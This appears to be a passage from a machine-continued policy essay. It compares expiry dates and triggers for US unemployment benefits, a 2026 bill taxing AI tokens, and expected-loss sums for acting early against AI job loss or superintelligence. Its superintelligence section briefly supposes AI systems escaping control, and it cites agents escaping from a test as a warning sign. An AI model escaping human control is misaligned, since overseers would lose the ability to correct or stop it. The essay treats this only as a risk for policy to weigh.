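American emergency benefits have usually ended, sometimes abruptly, but people who would rather wait often fear that a new programme will never end. The federal pandemic benefits expired in September 2021, and 26 states had already withdrawn from them in June or July. In January 2014, the maximum number of extra weeks of benefits for jobless people fell from 67 to zero.

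These benefits had expiry dates, so Congress could end them by doing nothing. Ending a permanent programme requires Congress to act, and the people who gain from it will lobby to keep it. In 1954, for example, Congress began subsidising wool and mohair, partly to secure wool for military uniforms. The military stopped treating wool as a strategic material in 1960, but farmers kept the subsidy until the mid-1990s, and Congress revived support for wool and mohair in 2002.

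Suppose the early programme in the worked example has an even chance of outliving its purpose and costing another 10. The expected cost of acting now rises from 10 to 15, and acting now is the cheapest option only if the chance of the shock is above 72%, instead of 44%. An expiry date would remove much of that extra cost, though it would suit a training grant better than investment accounts, which take decades to build up.

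### Triggers

Policies that take effect at a trigger, such as a set unemployment rate, are a compromise between acting early and waiting. The United States has used a trigger for unemployment insurance since 1970. When a state's unemployment is high enough, the extended benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks to regular benefits, and the federal government and the state normally each pay half (Congressional Research Service, *Unemployment Insurance*).

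In every state, extended benefits start when the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits, reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its average in the same period of the previous two years. States can also choose to use the ordinary unemployment rate, which provides 13 extra weeks of benefits at 6.5% or 20 at 8%, if that rate is at least 110% of its level in either of the previous two years.

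A badly chosen indicator can end help while people still need it. The insured unemployment rate excludes people who have used up regular benefits and moved to an extension, so it falls as people stay unemployed for longer. In Minnesota, its drop to 4.8% in late 2020 ended extended benefits for about 25,000 people. The rate would have been 7.4% if it had included people on extensions, according to Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021) in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*. They count 33 states and territories where the same flaw ended extended benefits early, though Congress soon renewed a separate extension that covered many of the same people.

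The comparison with earlier years would be a problem if AI reduced employment permanently. Suppose unemployment rose from 4% to 8% and stayed there. After about two years, 8% would no longer exceed the rate in either earlier year, and the extra benefits would stop even though no more jobs had appeared.

Triggers can also fire too late or too often. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment didn't reach 6.5% until October 2008, ten months into a recession. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a more sensitive rule, which starts benefits when unemployment rises half a percentage point above its recent low. It works well with national figures, but state figures are less precise, and with them the rule often fired even though unemployment then stayed flat or fell.

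Preparing early can be worthwhile even with some false alarms. In the worked example, preparing costs 2.4 less than waiting when the shock has a 20% chance. Each false alarm costs 8, so preparing remains cheaper as long as the trigger fires in fewer than about 38% of the cases where no shock comes. A false alarm that extends benefits also helps some people who are out of work for other reasons, but one that taxes or restricts a technology has no similar advantage.

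Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 designs for automatically extending unemployment benefits over the years 2001 to 2015. They found, to their surprise, that Congress's improvised extensions had gone to people in weaker job markets than the automatic rules would have reached for the same cost. But Congress let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012, and an automatic system would have avoided those lapses for about the same money. Congress's record in recessions may not carry over to AI, where lawmakers would have to recognise an unfamiliar kind of job loss.

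Some members of Congress want triggers designed specifically for AI. In August 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill to tax major AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever raises more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue when unemployment is at or below 5%, and rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

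Under the bill's indicator, nobody has to decide whether AI caused a layoff, but the tax on AI would also rise in an ordinary recession. Anthropic would expand benefits and slow displacement at roughly 10% unemployment. US unemployment has reached 10% in three periods since the Second World War (1982–83, 2009 and 2020), and AI didn't cause any of them.

An unemployment trigger could also miss severe displacement. In Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario, most of the people AI keeps out of work stop looking for jobs, so unemployment rises only to about 6%. Anthropic's measures for 10% unemployment would then never begin. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, the share of people in the labour force and workers' share of national income. Lawmakers could include one of these in the trigger, but wages and participation also change for other reasons, such as an ageing population.

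A later Congress can change any trigger. Lawmakers weakened the extended benefits trigger in 1980, when they stopped counting people on extended benefits toward it. They have also been generous. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* lists 11 later laws that amended the emergency extension of 2008. As unemployment neared the level that would trigger a tax rise, AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby against it, while people who had just lost their jobs would lobby for the benefits.

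### The same sums for superintelligence

Many people who fear superintelligence think a late response would save nothing. If they are right, waiting would cost 100*p* in the worked example. Preparing would also be useless if nobody could shut down a system that had already escaped control. Acting now would still cost 10 + 40*p*, so it would then be the cheapest option when *p* was above about 17%, instead of 44%.

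The threshold falls much further if the loss is larger. If losing control would mean a loss of 10,000, and acting early would still prevent 60% of it, acting is worthwhile when the chance is above about one in 600. So someone can favour strict limits while thinking disaster unlikely. But with a big enough imagined loss, this reasoning could justify almost any precaution. Advocates therefore still need evidence that the danger is real and that their measure would reduce it.

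Opponents can change other numbers. Keep the original loss of 100, but suppose a ban would also mean losing medicines and other benefits worth 40, which raises the loss from acting to 50. Acting then has the lowest expected loss only if the risk is above 83%. If the benefits are worth 50 or more, acting never has the lowest expected loss. Far less would be lost in a one-year pause than under a permanent ban, so a much smaller risk would justify a pause.

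Someone who worries about China might instead say that a limit on American companies would still leave a loss of 95, because a rival would build the system anyway. Acting would then give up 10 to prevent a loss of at most 5. A treaty that China kept to would restore most of the benefit, so the case for acting early depends heavily on whether inspectors could enforce one.

Option value also works differently for superintelligence than for job loss. Employers go on adopting AI while the government waits to act on jobs. But building a superintelligent system is itself the step that people might be unable to undo, so a pause keeps the choice open, like leaving the valley dry. Fisher's conditions still apply, so a pause has little option value if researchers learn nothing from it, or if rivals finish the system in the meantime and take away the choice.

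In their July letter, AI employees asked for something close to preparing, with tools to slow development ready if governments needed them. A trigger could put these tools to use, but it would have to respond to a warning sign, such as agents escaping from a test, because responding after a loss of control would be too late. It would also be much harder to design than a trigger for unemployment benefits, which economists can check against decades of recessions, because there is no comparable record for superintelligence to show how often an alarm would be false or late.

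A person can consistently favor waiting on AI job loss and acting early on superintelligence. Suppose she gives each shock a 20% chance and a loss of 100. She thinks late help for workers would cut the loss to 50, so waiting on jobs has an expected loss of 12, less than preparing or acting early. She thinks late action on superintelligence would save nothing, so waiting has an expected loss of 20, compared with 18 for acting early. Noah Smith's position is similar, though he was writing about AI's security risks in general.

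Someone could also consistently act early on job loss and wait on superintelligence. They might put the chance of mass displacement at 50%, where acting now has the lowest cost in the original example, and the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at one in 10,000. Even with a loss of 10,000, waiting on superintelligence would then cost 1 and acting more than 10. If they raised the chance of losing control to 1%, waiting would cost 100 and acting only 50. To justify waiting, they would then have to believe that the limit would prevent much less of the loss or cost more than 60.
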